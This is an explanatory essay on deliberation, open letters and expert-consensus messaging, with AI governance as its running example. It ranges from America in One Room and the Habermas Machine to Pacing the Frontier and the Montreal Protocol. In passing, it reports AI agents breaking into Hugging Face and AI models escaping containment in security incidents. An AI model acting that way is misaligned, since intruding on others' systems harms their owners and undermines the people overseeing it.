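The best-known test of whether deliberation changes minds took place near Dallas in September 2019. Fishkin and colleagues recruited just over 500 registered voters through a national random sample and brought them to a hotel for a long weekend called America in One Room. The voters received briefing materials that advisers from both parties had checked, talked in small moderated groups, and questioned experts and politicians about immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. A control group of about 840 people stayed at home and answered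 the same questionnaires.

In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), Fishkin and colleagues reported that after a weekend of deliberation, Democrats and Republicans had moved closer together on most of the 26 proposals that had divided them most sharply. The share of Republican participants who thought undocumented immigrants should have to return to their home countries before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. Democrats' support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62% to 21%. Members of the two parties also felt warmer towards each other, by more than ten points on a 100-point scale.

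The control group answered the same questions, so events in the news are unlikely to explain the difference. But people who agree to spend a weekend discussing politics may be unusually open to persuasion, and that is harder to rule out. The experiment also tested the weekend as a whole, so it can't show whether the briefings, the experts or just having dinner with people from the other side caused the difference.

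Mixing people with different views probably mattered. In a 2005 experiment in Colorado, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had small groups of mostly like-minded residents discuss climate change and two other subjects. Liberals from Boulder became more liberal and conservatives from Colorado Springs more conservative. The groups also had no balanced briefing or trained moderator, so an organizer who gets people talking without any of these measures may widen a disagreement.

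Fishkin and colleagues went back to the participants about a year later. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024) reports that participants differed significantly from the control group in how they intended to vote in 2020 and how they did vote. The article attributes these differences to greater political engagement, such as following the news more closely. This is an impressive effect for one weekend, but it is not the same as lasting agreement, because a voter can pay more attention to politics for a year and still drift back to their party's position on immigration.

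Bringing 500 people to a hotel is expensive. In 2021, Fishkin's team held a second experiment, on climate and energy, online. Software managed the discussion among the 962 participants, for example by giving quiet people a turn. Opinions changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions. If software can replace the moderators, organizers could afford to include many more people, though each would still have to give up many hours.

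### Polis

Other software is meant to find common ground among people who never meet. Polis, an open-source tool developed in Seattle, lets participants submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. Participants can't reply to statements, so they can't argue there. The software groups people who vote alike.

It then looks for statements that all the groups support. Its score, called group-informed consensus, is roughly the share agreeing in each group multiplied together. (The software also adjusts for statements that few people have voted on.) Suppose there are two groups, one with 80% of the participants and one with 20%:

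| Statement | Agree in large group | Agree in small group | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 78% | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 |
| B | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42 |
| C | 90% | 50% | 82% | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |

Statement A would beat B in an ordinary vote, but B scores higher because a majority of each group accepts it. Multiplying gives a small group as much influence on the score as a large one, which is useful when the aim is agreement across groups that usually disagree.

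Statement C has the highest score even though the small group is evenly split on it, so a high score doesn't always mean that every group agrees. Adding a third group also lowers scores, so a statement with 65% support in all three groups would get only 0.27. Organizers should report each group's level of support alongside the score, and shouldn't compare scores from conversations with different numbers of groups.

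Polis also shares GM Nation's weakness if anyone can join, since it can only find the groups that turn up.

Taiwan used Polis in 2015 to discuss Uber. Participants first divided into supporters and opponents of the company, but over several weeks they found statements that both groups accepted, such as that drivers should have proper insurance. The government used these statements in talks with Uber and the taxi companies, and later in new rules. The method can find agreement on points like insurance because people can want insured drivers whatever they think of Uber.

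### The Habermas Machine

Polis can only choose among statements that participants wrote. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system that writes new ones, and named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that people can reach agreement through a free and equal exchange of reasons. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described the Habermas Machine in *Science* in October 2024. It works as follows:

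1. About five people each write down their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system picks the one that does best across the predicted rankings.
4. The participants read the leading drafts and write criticisms.
5. The system revises the text in the same way, and the participants choose a final version.

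The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. When they compared the machine's statements with those of human mediators who had seen the same opinions, they preferred the machine's 56% of the time. They also rated the machine's statements as clearer and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. The researchers found that the revised statements gave weight to dissenters' criticisms and did not just repeat the majority's view. They got similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative group of 200 people.

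These effects are modest, and the human mediators were paid members of the public, not professionals. A skilled mediator would also ask participants what they meant and perhaps discover a compromise nobody had written down. Melanie Garson, a conflict resolution expert at University College London, pointed out to the *Guardian* that participants had no chance to explain their feelings to one another and so develop empathy. The system also didn't brief participants or check their facts, so five people with the same false belief could get a well-written statement of it. Choosing drafts by predicted approval may also favor vague wording, as a 90% rule does.

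Google DeepMind has since published code for the procedure, and other teams are building related tools. About fifty people interested in such tools, including researchers from AI companies, met in Seoul in 2026, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation*. Some developers no longer look for a single shared text. Curto (2026), in *KITA AI*, presents a system that reports disagreement as a result, with the reasons for each position. Its participants are language models playing the roles of people affected by a policy. Officials could use it before a real deliberation to find out whom they had forgotten to invite, but it can't show that anyone consents to the policy, because no citizens take part.

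### Deliberations on AI

Several groups have recently used these methods on AI. In November 2025, forty citizens of French-speaking Switzerland met in an assembly that produced 20 proposals, as the EPFL AI Center reports in *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The organizers also surveyed 734 residents of the region. After GM Nation, Pidgeon and colleagues had recommended routinely including a representative survey, because without one nobody can tell how much the participants differ from everyone else.

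The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit, asked people to help define political bias in chatbots. The project produced 400 test prompts and 107 criteria for judging the answers, with more than 70% agreement across political groups on what counts as bias, according to CIP's *Democracy and AI*. This is closer to a rule than what most public deliberations produce, because a developer can run the prompts and publish the results, and an outsider can repeat the test.

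Taiwan offers the clearest example of a link between public deliberation and a law. In 2024 its digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and chose about 450 of the people who volunteered to discuss online fraud, including advertisements that used AI to imitate celebrities. Participants supported making platforms responsible for the scam advertisements they carried, and parliament passed a law with such provisions that summer. Scams were already unpopular, so parliament might have passed the law anyway. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, has since become a prominent advocate of this approach and discussed it with Frazier (2026) in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*.

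Others want deliberation on a global scale. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that published a white paper in July 2026, wants citizens to have a regular place in international talks on AI. The political theorist Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes an assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Independence would protect the assembly from the people with most to gain, but no one would be obliged to act on its conclusions. If seats were allotted by population, Americans would hold only about 40 of every 1,000, and the American government could reject the result as other countries' opinion.

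The Future of Life Institute, which organized the Pro-Human AI Declaration, lists a Pro-Human Assembly 2026 among its recent projects. In September the institute's president called for licenses for AI companies, criminal liability for executives and a halt to the most dangerous work (Aguirre, 2026, in *Statement*). A sponsor with such firm views can still run a fair process, but outsiders would have good reason to check who selected the assembly's members and wrote its briefings. If supporters of the declaration did both, the assembly's conclusions would add little to what the declaration's signatures already show.

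### Who sets the agenda

The same suspicion applies to every sponsor. Like the organizers of Asilomar, a sponsor can narrow the question, and it usually also picks the witnesses and reading material. An assembly that hears only about how to make AI safer, for example, will not recommend stopping its development.

Organizers can limit their own influence by sharing control with people who disagree. GM Nation's steering board had members from across the range of opinion on GM crops, and in Denmark the citizens choose the questions for the conference and help choose the experts. Publishing the briefings lets critics check them for bias. These measures don't help when every organizer considers a question settled, so participants should also be free to say that they were asked the wrong question.

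### When only the participants change

A deliberation changes the minds of those who attend, but they are a tiny share of the public. In America in One Room, voters in the control group, who stayed at home, didn't change their views in the same way. If an assembly recommends a policy that most people would reject, a government that adopts it may lose the next election.

Citizens who didn't serve on a panel can use its conclusions as advice. In Oregon, panels of about 20 randomly selected voters have studied ballot measures for several days and written a page of findings and arguments, which the state mailed to every household with a voter. Researchers found that people who read the page knew more about the measure. In Ireland, 64% of a citizens' assembly voted in 2017 to allow abortion for any reason, at least in early pregnancy. In a referendum the following year, 66% of voters agreed to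 remove the constitutional ban. The assembly may have persuaded some of them, but it more certainly showed nervous politicians that ordinary people could discuss the subject and reach a clear view.

A referendum also makes agreement common knowledge, which an assembly's report cannot do. Most questions about technology will not go to a referendum, so the organizers need journalists, teachers or campaigners to spread the assembly's arguments.

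### When governments ignore the result

Governments ignore the results of many public deliberations, or adopt only the convenient parts. In 2019 President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of the French citizens' convention on climate "without filter". Its 150 members produced 149 proposals, and the government dropped or weakened many of them. When the members met again in 2021, they gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

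Elected politicians have a fair defense, because voters can remove them but not an assembly that gave bad advice. Joss (1998) surveyed and interviewed members of the Danish parliament for *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* and concluded that participation should support the usual political process, not replace it. Parliament took some notice of the conferences, and after the 1987 conference on gene technology it decided not to fund work on animals in a research program. But support for the conferences was fragile, and in 2011 the government ended the Board of Technology's public funding.

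A politician who keeps the final say can still promise to answer each recommendation by a fixed date and explain any rejection. The Cambridge council went further than most sponsors by keeping the riskiest experiments on hold while the board worked and then voting on what the board proposed. An AI company or a government could likewise delay one specific decision, such as whether to release a certain kind of agent, until a citizens' panel had reported on it. Since the sponsor would give something up by waiting, participants would have some reason to believe it wanted their answer.

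## Publishing the agreement: signed statements and messages that experts agree

Deliberation changes the views of the people who take part, and an expert panel may only record what its members already thought. Somebody still has to tell everyone else what was agreed. Publishing the agreement can persuade people. It can also change what they do without changing their opinions, because many people act on a view only if they expect others to share it.

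The economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott showed this in an experiment with young married men in Riyadh, published in 2020. In private, 87% of the men said that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but on average they guessed that only 63% of the others agreed. The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure, then offered all of them a choice between a gift card and a service that would help their wives find work. Of the men who had learned the true figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the rest.

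### How far people misjudge support

Psychologists call this kind of shared mistake about other people's views pluralistic ignorance. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked 6,119 US adults to guess what share of Americans supported four climate policies, then compared the guesses with national polls from the same year (*Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*).

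| Policy | Actual support | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar power on public lands | 80% | 43% |
| Carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, returned through tax breaks | 67% | 37% |
| Green New Deal | 66% | 38% |
| All electricity from renewable sources | 66% | 40% |

Republicans gave the lowest estimates of support, but Democrats also put it below half for every policy. People were no more accurate about their own state than about the country.

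The real gap may be somewhat smaller than the table suggests. Many guesses clustered around 50% and 25%, so some people probably picked a round number, and guessing 50% underestimates support for a popular policy. The polls used the same descriptions as the guessing questions, so differences in wording don't explain the gap. But support for a policy often falls when people consider its drawbacks, and some respondents may have been guessing how many Americans would back the policy in a real political fight.

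People also underestimate how many others would pay to fight global warming. In 2021 and 2022 the Gallup World Poll asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month for this purpose. Sixty-nine percent said yes, but on average people guessed that only 43% of others would, and the average guess was too low in every country. For each additional percentage point of others they expected to contribute, people were 0.46 points more likely to be willing themselves. If the expectation caused the willingness, correcting the whole 26-point error would raise the share willing to contribute by about 12 points. But people also tend to assume that others resemble them, so their own willingness may partly cause the expectation, and the gain would then be smaller. The Riyadh experiment avoids this problem because the researchers chose at random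 who learned the true figure.

### Granovetter's thresholds

Small differences in how many others each person waits for can decide whether a group acts at all. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number of others who must act before that person will. Its main example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join. Those two are enough for the third, and this continues until all 100 have joined.

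Now replace the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2.

| Step | Rioters in first crowd (0, 1, 2, 3 … 99) | Rioters in second crowd (0, 2, 2, 3 … 99) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 |

At each step, the people who riot are those whose threshold is no higher than the number already rioting. In the second crowd, one person riots, but everyone else needs at least two others to riot first, so the riot stops there. The average threshold is almost identical in the two crowds (49.50 and 49.51). If all 100 people had a threshold of one, the crowd would be more willing to riot on average, yet nobody would riot because nobody would go first.

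Granovetter concludes that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what a group does. A newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker. Similarly, an open letter with only one signature may come from a workplace where nearly everybody would have signed in slightly different circumstances.

### Releasing the names together

An organizer can get past such a gap by collecting signatures in private and publishing them together. In the second crowd, three names would be enough. The person with a threshold of 0 would sign anyway, and each of the two people with a threshold of 2 would see two other names. Once those three names were public, the person with a threshold of 3 would add theirs, and the rest would follow in turn. The organizer can make this an explicit promise, for example by agreeing to publish no names until 50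 people have signed.

This works only if people trust the organizer to keep their names secret in the meantime, which matters a great deal when they are criticizing their employer. It also won't add signatures from people who would refuse no matter who else signed.

Unlike telling each person privately how much support there is, a public list also creates common knowledge. Suppose two AI companies would each slow down if the other did. A researcher who had interviewed both could tell each one that its rival was willing. Company A would then know that B was willing, but not whether B had heard the same about A. If B hadn't, B would keep racing, so A would have reason to keep racing too. A public statement signed by both removes this doubt, because each company knows the other has seen it.

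Kyle Thomas and colleagues tested this in 2014 with a game about a butcher and a baker. Each could earn a guaranteed amount by working alone, or more by making hot dogs together if both turned up. Players chose to work together much more often when a loudspeaker had announced the good hot dog price to both than when a messenger had told each separately.

### The Russell-Einstein Manifesto

The Russell-Einstein Manifesto, the best-known scientists' statement of the last century, had only eleven signers. The philosopher Bertrand Russell presented it in London on 9 July 1955, after the United States and the Soviet Union had both developed hydrogen bombs. Albert Einstein had signed it in April, a few days before he died. The signers urged governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes, and to settle their disputes peacefully.

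Russell wanted signatories from both sides of the Cold War. The French Communist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld and several Americans signed, but no Soviet scientist did. Joliot-Curie and the American geneticist Hermann Muller each attached a reservation, as diplomats do when they join a consensus but dislike some of the wording.

The manifesto also called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger. In July 1957, 22 of them, including Americans, Russians and a Chinese physicist, met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting. Joseph Rotblat, who had signed the manifesto, became secretary-general of the conferences that followed. Unlike an open letter, the discussions were private, and scientists attended as individuals, so they could try out ideas without committing their governments.

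Supporters often credit Pugwash with helping to bring about the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. The clearest evidence is a joint proposal that American and Soviet scientists made at a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962. The superpowers had been negotiating since 1958 and could not agree on how to distinguish a secret underground test from an earthquake. The Americans wanted to send inspectors, but Soviet leaders suspected them of wanting to spy. The scientists proposed sealed automatic seismographs, nicknamed black boxes, that would reduce the need for inspections. In December, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered President Kennedy three such stations on Soviet territory and two or three inspections a year.

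The Americans wanted at least seven inspections, and the talks stalled. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, so nobody needed the black boxes. The best-documented Pugwash idea therefore became part of a Soviet offer, but the broader ban it was meant for never happened.

Pugwash may still have helped in ways harder to document. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had attended a Pugwash conference, and the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that such contacts influenced Soviet policy. But the missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev, and the public had worried for years about radioactive fallout. Either could have led to a partial ban without Pugwash. The link between the manifesto and the conferences is much easier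 to show, since the signers asked for a conference and one of them organized it.

### AI statements in 2023 and 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a letter asking AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. No laboratory is known to have paused because of it, and *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that current systems are substantially more powerful than GPT-4.

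In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Signing was easy because the statement did not commit anyone to a specific action.

Later campaigners asked for more. In September 2025 about 200 public figures and experts called for international "red lines" around the most dangerous uses and behaviors of AI. They suggested that global forums could endorse the red lines by 2026 and that governments could eventually negotiate a treaty, according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*. A month later FLI published a call to prohibit superintelligence, in wording that the Pro-Human AI Declaration reused. CyberScoop lists Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint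 Chiefs of Staff, among the call's signers. Hardly anyone from the leading laboratories signed, and when the call came out, its signers included only two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The signers wrote that AI might soon automate AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

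The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, but they wanted the means to do so later. This probably explains much of the difference between two signatures from OpenAI and Anthropic in October and hundreds in July, because an employee who would never support a ban can still support preparing for one.

About four fifths of the 1,386 people who had signed by November were on the list by the end of the first day, and nobody had to be the only critic at their company. The list included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

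The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the wording for separating preparation from action, and for using "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could cause human extinction, called the wording "softpedaling". He complained that "address emerging risks" could mean either fixing today's security failures or preventing machines from replacing humanity. thezvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate, but answered that far fewer people would have signed if the letter had said "stop". Both are probably right. The vague phrase brought in more people, but it made it common knowledge only that they all wanted the tools, and their reasons may differ a great deal.

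News reports also changed what the public heard. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) misstated the request in its headline, though it quoted the text correctly. Seven weeks later, the *Wall Street Journal* article *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026, excerpt) reported that more than 1,000 researchers had endorsed a coordinated slowdown. Signers who had wanted only the option of a slowdown could be cited as supporting one.

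OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement at once, and OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. On 12 September Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX supported him, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. The July statement may have shown the chief executives that many of their own senior staff would back them. But it is hard to say how much the statement contributed, because an Anthropic researcher had also just resigned with a widely shared warning about the end of the world, and Amodei was already a signer.

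The government did not grant the signers' request. President Trump dismissed the September call the next day, blaming "negative forces" for raising "things that won't happen". On 29 September the White House announced an executive order and a voluntary accord with companies, which *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) described as part of the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them. In October the White House gave a new task force 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI (DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). Nothing published so far connects the task force to the statement, though officials may have had it in mind.

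### The October letter and three others

On 13 October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries made a more specific demand, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). They wanted an international body to set standards for containing AI models that can carry out cyberattacks, and to keep a register of serious failures. Developers would have to report every security incident in which containment failed, and the body would eventually publish the reports. They said that until governments had set this up, anyone developing or testing such models should immediately adopt strict containment and isolate the models from outside networks.

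The signers included the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They called the recent failures irresponsible negligence by the ordinary standards of cybersecurity, according to CNN Chile's *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo* (2026). Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the incidents were mainly engineering failures, not signs of existential risk. Someone with that view could still support better containment, so his absence doesn't show which part of the letter he objected to, if any.

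Two recent government actions shouldn't be credited to this letter, because both happened in the two weeks before it came out. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) notes that Canada's AI minister has proposed an international "technology stability board" with a system for reporting incidents. The US government has also lifted a block on companies giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models.

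Several other groups published letters at about the same time. In *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, Pielemeier (2026) compared four of them for the Global Network Initiative (GNI), a human rights organization that helped produce the last one in the table.

| Letter | Signers | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* (July) | 1,386 AI company employees | Tools to pace automated AI development |
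| *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September) | More than 200, many of them evaluators and academics | Conditions that make outside evaluation credible |
| *Trust Needs Evidence* (October) | 141 academics, officials, company staff and others | Independent evaluation that is comparable across countries |
| *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance* (October) | 84, mostly from Africa, Asia and Latin America | Inclusive oversight based on human rights |

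All four groups were worried about the pace of AI development and wanted some form of independent oversight, and three of them wanted shared standards. Yet few people signed more than one letter. Pielemeier sees this as a failure of coordination, because the organizers worked separately and put forward different priorities.

These four groups are largely separate, unlike the AI panels that share Bengio and other leading experts, so their similar worries count for more as evidence. They are a weaker coalition, though, because no single request had more than 1,386 of the roughly 1,800 signatures across the lists, and an official who wanted to act would have to choose among the requests.

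### Does telling people that experts agree persuade them?

Potential supporters can see from a signed letter how many others have already signed. A message such as "97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change" is meant to give the public evidence. In 2015 Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed the gateway belief model to explain how such a message might work. In the model, people first raise their estimate of how many scientists agree. They then become more worried about climate change and more certain that it is real and caused by humans. Finally, they become more willing to support action.

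In their experiment with about 1,100 Americans, the message raised estimates of scientific agreement by about 13 percentage points. Its effects on the later steps were much smaller. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale who reanalyzed the data in 2017, pointed out that people who had seen the message did not support action significantly more than people who hadn't. Van der Linden's team replied with a larger experiment on more than 6,000 Americans and again found that the message affected policy support indirectly, through the beliefs in between. This leaves some doubt about whether changes in those beliefs caused the changes in support, because only exposure to the message was randomly assigned.

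Bojana Većkalov and many colleagues ran the broadest test, published in 2024, with 10,527 people in 27 countries. They measured effects in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect of the 97% message | Share of the comparison group below the average person who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.47 | 68% |
| Beliefs about climate change | 0.06 to 0.10 | 52% to 54% |
| Worry | 0.05 (could be zero) | 52% |
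| Support for public action | No direct effect found | About 50% |

The last column assumes that answers follow a bell curve. A message with no effect would score 50%. People learned what scientists thought but hardly changed their own views. A second version of the message, which added that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis, had no further effect.

The message worked better on people who had not heard it before or who had badly underestimated how much experts agree. These included people on the political right and people with little trust in climate scientists, so the message did not drive the two sides further apart. But the participants were volunteers from online panels. They saw one message and answered straight afterwards, so the experiment can't show whether the small effects would fade in a month or build up over years of repetition.

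A campaigner who wants public support for a policy is therefore unlikely to gain much by announcing that experts agree. People can accept the experts' view of the facts and still reject a policy because of its cost. With AI, experts also disagree about the largest risks. A message claiming consensus on the chance of extinction would be false, and one well-known dissenter could expose it. It would be more honest to publicize the support among safety specialists for outside audits.

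### Organized doubt and party cues

Opponents of regulation acted as if they believed the gateway model long before it had a name. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product". *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, traces how a small group of scientists helped dispute the evidence on smoking, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They did not have to win the argument, because people who think scientists are divided have a reason to wait. In 2002 the strategist Frank Luntz told Republicans that voters would change their views on global warming if they came to think the science was settled, so he advised the party to keep stressing uncertainty.

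One product of this effort was the Oregon Petition, which has circulated since 1998 and claims that there is no convincing evidence that greenhouse gases will cause catastrophic warming. More than 31,000 Americans with science degrees have signed it. In 2017 van der Linden and colleagues tested how the petition changes the effect of the 97% message on a sample of about 2,200 Americans.

| What participants saw | Change in their estimate of scientific agreement |
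|---|---|
| The 97% message | +20 points |
| The petition | −9 points |
| The message, then the petition | About 0 |
| The message, a brief warning about misleading tactics, then the petition | +6 points |
| The message, a detailed explanation of the petition's flaws, then the petition | +13 points |

The petition canceled almost all of the message's effect, even though the petition alone had changed people's views less than the message alone. Warning people in advance preserved up to two thirds of the effect. But to give such a warning, campaigners have to know which misleading claim people will see. People in the experiment also got the warning immediately before the petition, which rarely happens in practice.

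People also take cues from their party, and these cues can outweigh a policy's content. In experiments that the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen published in 2003, students read about a generous or a strict welfare program. When they learned which party supported it, liberal students backed even a strict program if Democrats did, and conservative students backed even a generous one if Republicans did. Most said the details of the program had persuaded them.

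This gives politicians a way to undermine an expert message without disputing its facts. Romoser and colleagues report that after the Anthropic researcher's warning in September 2026, the White House adviser David Sacks and others accused him of coordinating with nonprofits that Republicans consider hostile to the AI industry. The researcher said he had acted alone. The accusation gave Republicans a reason to ignore the warning, whether or not it was correct. A list with signers as far apart politically as Bannon and Rice offers some protection, because members of either party can find a signer on their own side.

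### What a signature count leaves out

The Oregon Petition also shows that a large number of signatures can mean little. Perhaps ten million Americans had the degree required to sign, so about 0.3% of them did, and by the organizers' own count only 39 of the signers were trained in climatology. In 2003 the National Center for Science Education made fun of a similar list, signed by scientists with doubts about evolution. It collected signatures in favor of evolution, but only from scientists named Steve. About 1% of Americans have that name or a version of it, yet more than 1,400 Steves have signed, which is more than the total number of scientists on the doubters' list.

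The AI letters have the same problem in a milder form. The researcher Andrew Trask compared the first signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn. His figures, reproduced by thezvi, show that 9.8% of staff at Anthropic had signed, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind, or about 4% overall. Half of these signatures came from Anthropic, which had a fifth of the employees counted. The description "more than a thousand employees of rival companies" is accurate, but it suggests that the signatures were spread more evenly than they were.

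Saying that 96% of employees disagreed would be just as wrong, because some never saw the statement, some feared for their jobs, and some never sign anything. Counting everyone who didn't respond as an opponent is a useful check on a survey that most people answered, but here it shows only that at least 4% supported the statement.

Signatures aren't independent judgements either. Someone who is willing to sign only once 50 others have is signing partly because of them, and a junior researcher may sign because the chief scientist did. Releasing the names together helps people coordinate, but the total then partly measures how well the organizers recruited. Some signatures may also be fake. The early list for the 2023 pause letter included LeCun and China's president, Xi Jinping, neither of whom had signed.

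Readers also have to check who is missing from a list of signers. Tech Policy Press' *The world must decide how to govern AI* objects that most signers of another letter, which experts published in July 2026, belonged to American and European institutions, although its demands concerned everyone. Employees who sign also do not speak for their employer. *Suddenly everyone's discovered stationery*, by the newsletter writer sunshinefm, reports that four days before *Pacing the Frontier*, Meta backed an industry letter in favor of AI models that anyone can download. Meta's chief scientist then signed the employees' request for tools to slow development. Those tools would be harder to apply to models that anyone can download and modify.

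Organizers could make their numbers much more informative with little effort by publishing how many people they asked and how many declined, and by breaking the total down by employer and field. They could also survey the same group briefly and anonymously, with an option to disagree. For *Pacing the Frontier*, the most useful extra question would be which tools the signers would accept if their own company had to slow down first.

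## Turning agreement into binding rules

A statement has no legal force, however many people sign it, unless governments turn it into law. When a technology's effects cross borders, many governments usually have to do so. Political scientists have two well-known accounts of how shared ideas become international rules, one in which experts who advise governments lead the process and one in which campaigners do.

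### Epistemic communities

An epistemic community is a network of experts who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. In the *Introduction* to a special journal issue on these networks, Haas (1992) argued that they influence governments when a problem is technical and officials are uncertain. A minister who doesn't know what a chemical does can't tell what the country should want, and has to ask specialists. If the specialists in several countries belong to the same network, they give their governments the same account of cause and effect. The governments then start bargaining with compatible views of their interests and similar proposals.

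It is plausible that united experts influence governments, but this is hard to test. Cross (2013) complained in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most researchers had studied only groups of scientists, and only one case at a time. A study of one success can show that the experts advising governments were united, but not how often governments ignore equally united experts.

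### The norm life cycle

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink published the other account in 1998. In the first stage of their norm life cycle, advocates persuade a few states to adopt a new norm. After a tipping point, many other states quickly follow, mainly because they want to look legitimate and not stand out. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

Women's suffrage is one of Finnemore and Sikkink's main examples. Twenty countries adopted it in the 82 years after the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, and about 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Finnemore and Sikkink thought a norm rarely reaches a tipping point before about a third of all states have adopted it. Which states adopt it also matters, because some can defeat a norm's purpose by staying out.

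Haas's account predicts that the governments with the closest ties to the experts will move first, whereas Finnemore and Sikkink's predicts that late joiners will follow because others have joined, even if nobody pays or threatens them.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, threatened the ozone layer. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they drift up to the stratosphere. Sunlight there breaks them apart and releases chlorine, and one chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

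The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but European governments resisted deep cuts. In March 1985, countries signed a framework treaty, the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but required no cuts. They also agreed to keep working on a protocol, a further treaty with specific limits. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40% in a decade.

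In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. Industrial countries would freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels, then halve it by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet shown that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole, and the negotiators deliberately left it out of their discussions. Stronger evidence came within months. Governments therefore agreed on a first rule while part of the science was still open, and wrote a treaty that they could change:

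- **Reviews.** Panels of experts assess the science, the effects and the available technology at least every four years, and the parties then reconsider the limits.
- **Tightening by vote.** If the parties can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the list. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it. Since 1990 it has also needed a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
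- **Trade.** Parties may not buy the listed chemicals from countries outside the treaty, or sell to them.
- **Time and money.** Developing countries got an extra ten years, and in 1990 richer countries set up a fund to pay their costs of switching.
- **A threshold.** The protocol took effect only after countries with at least two thirds of world consumption had joined.

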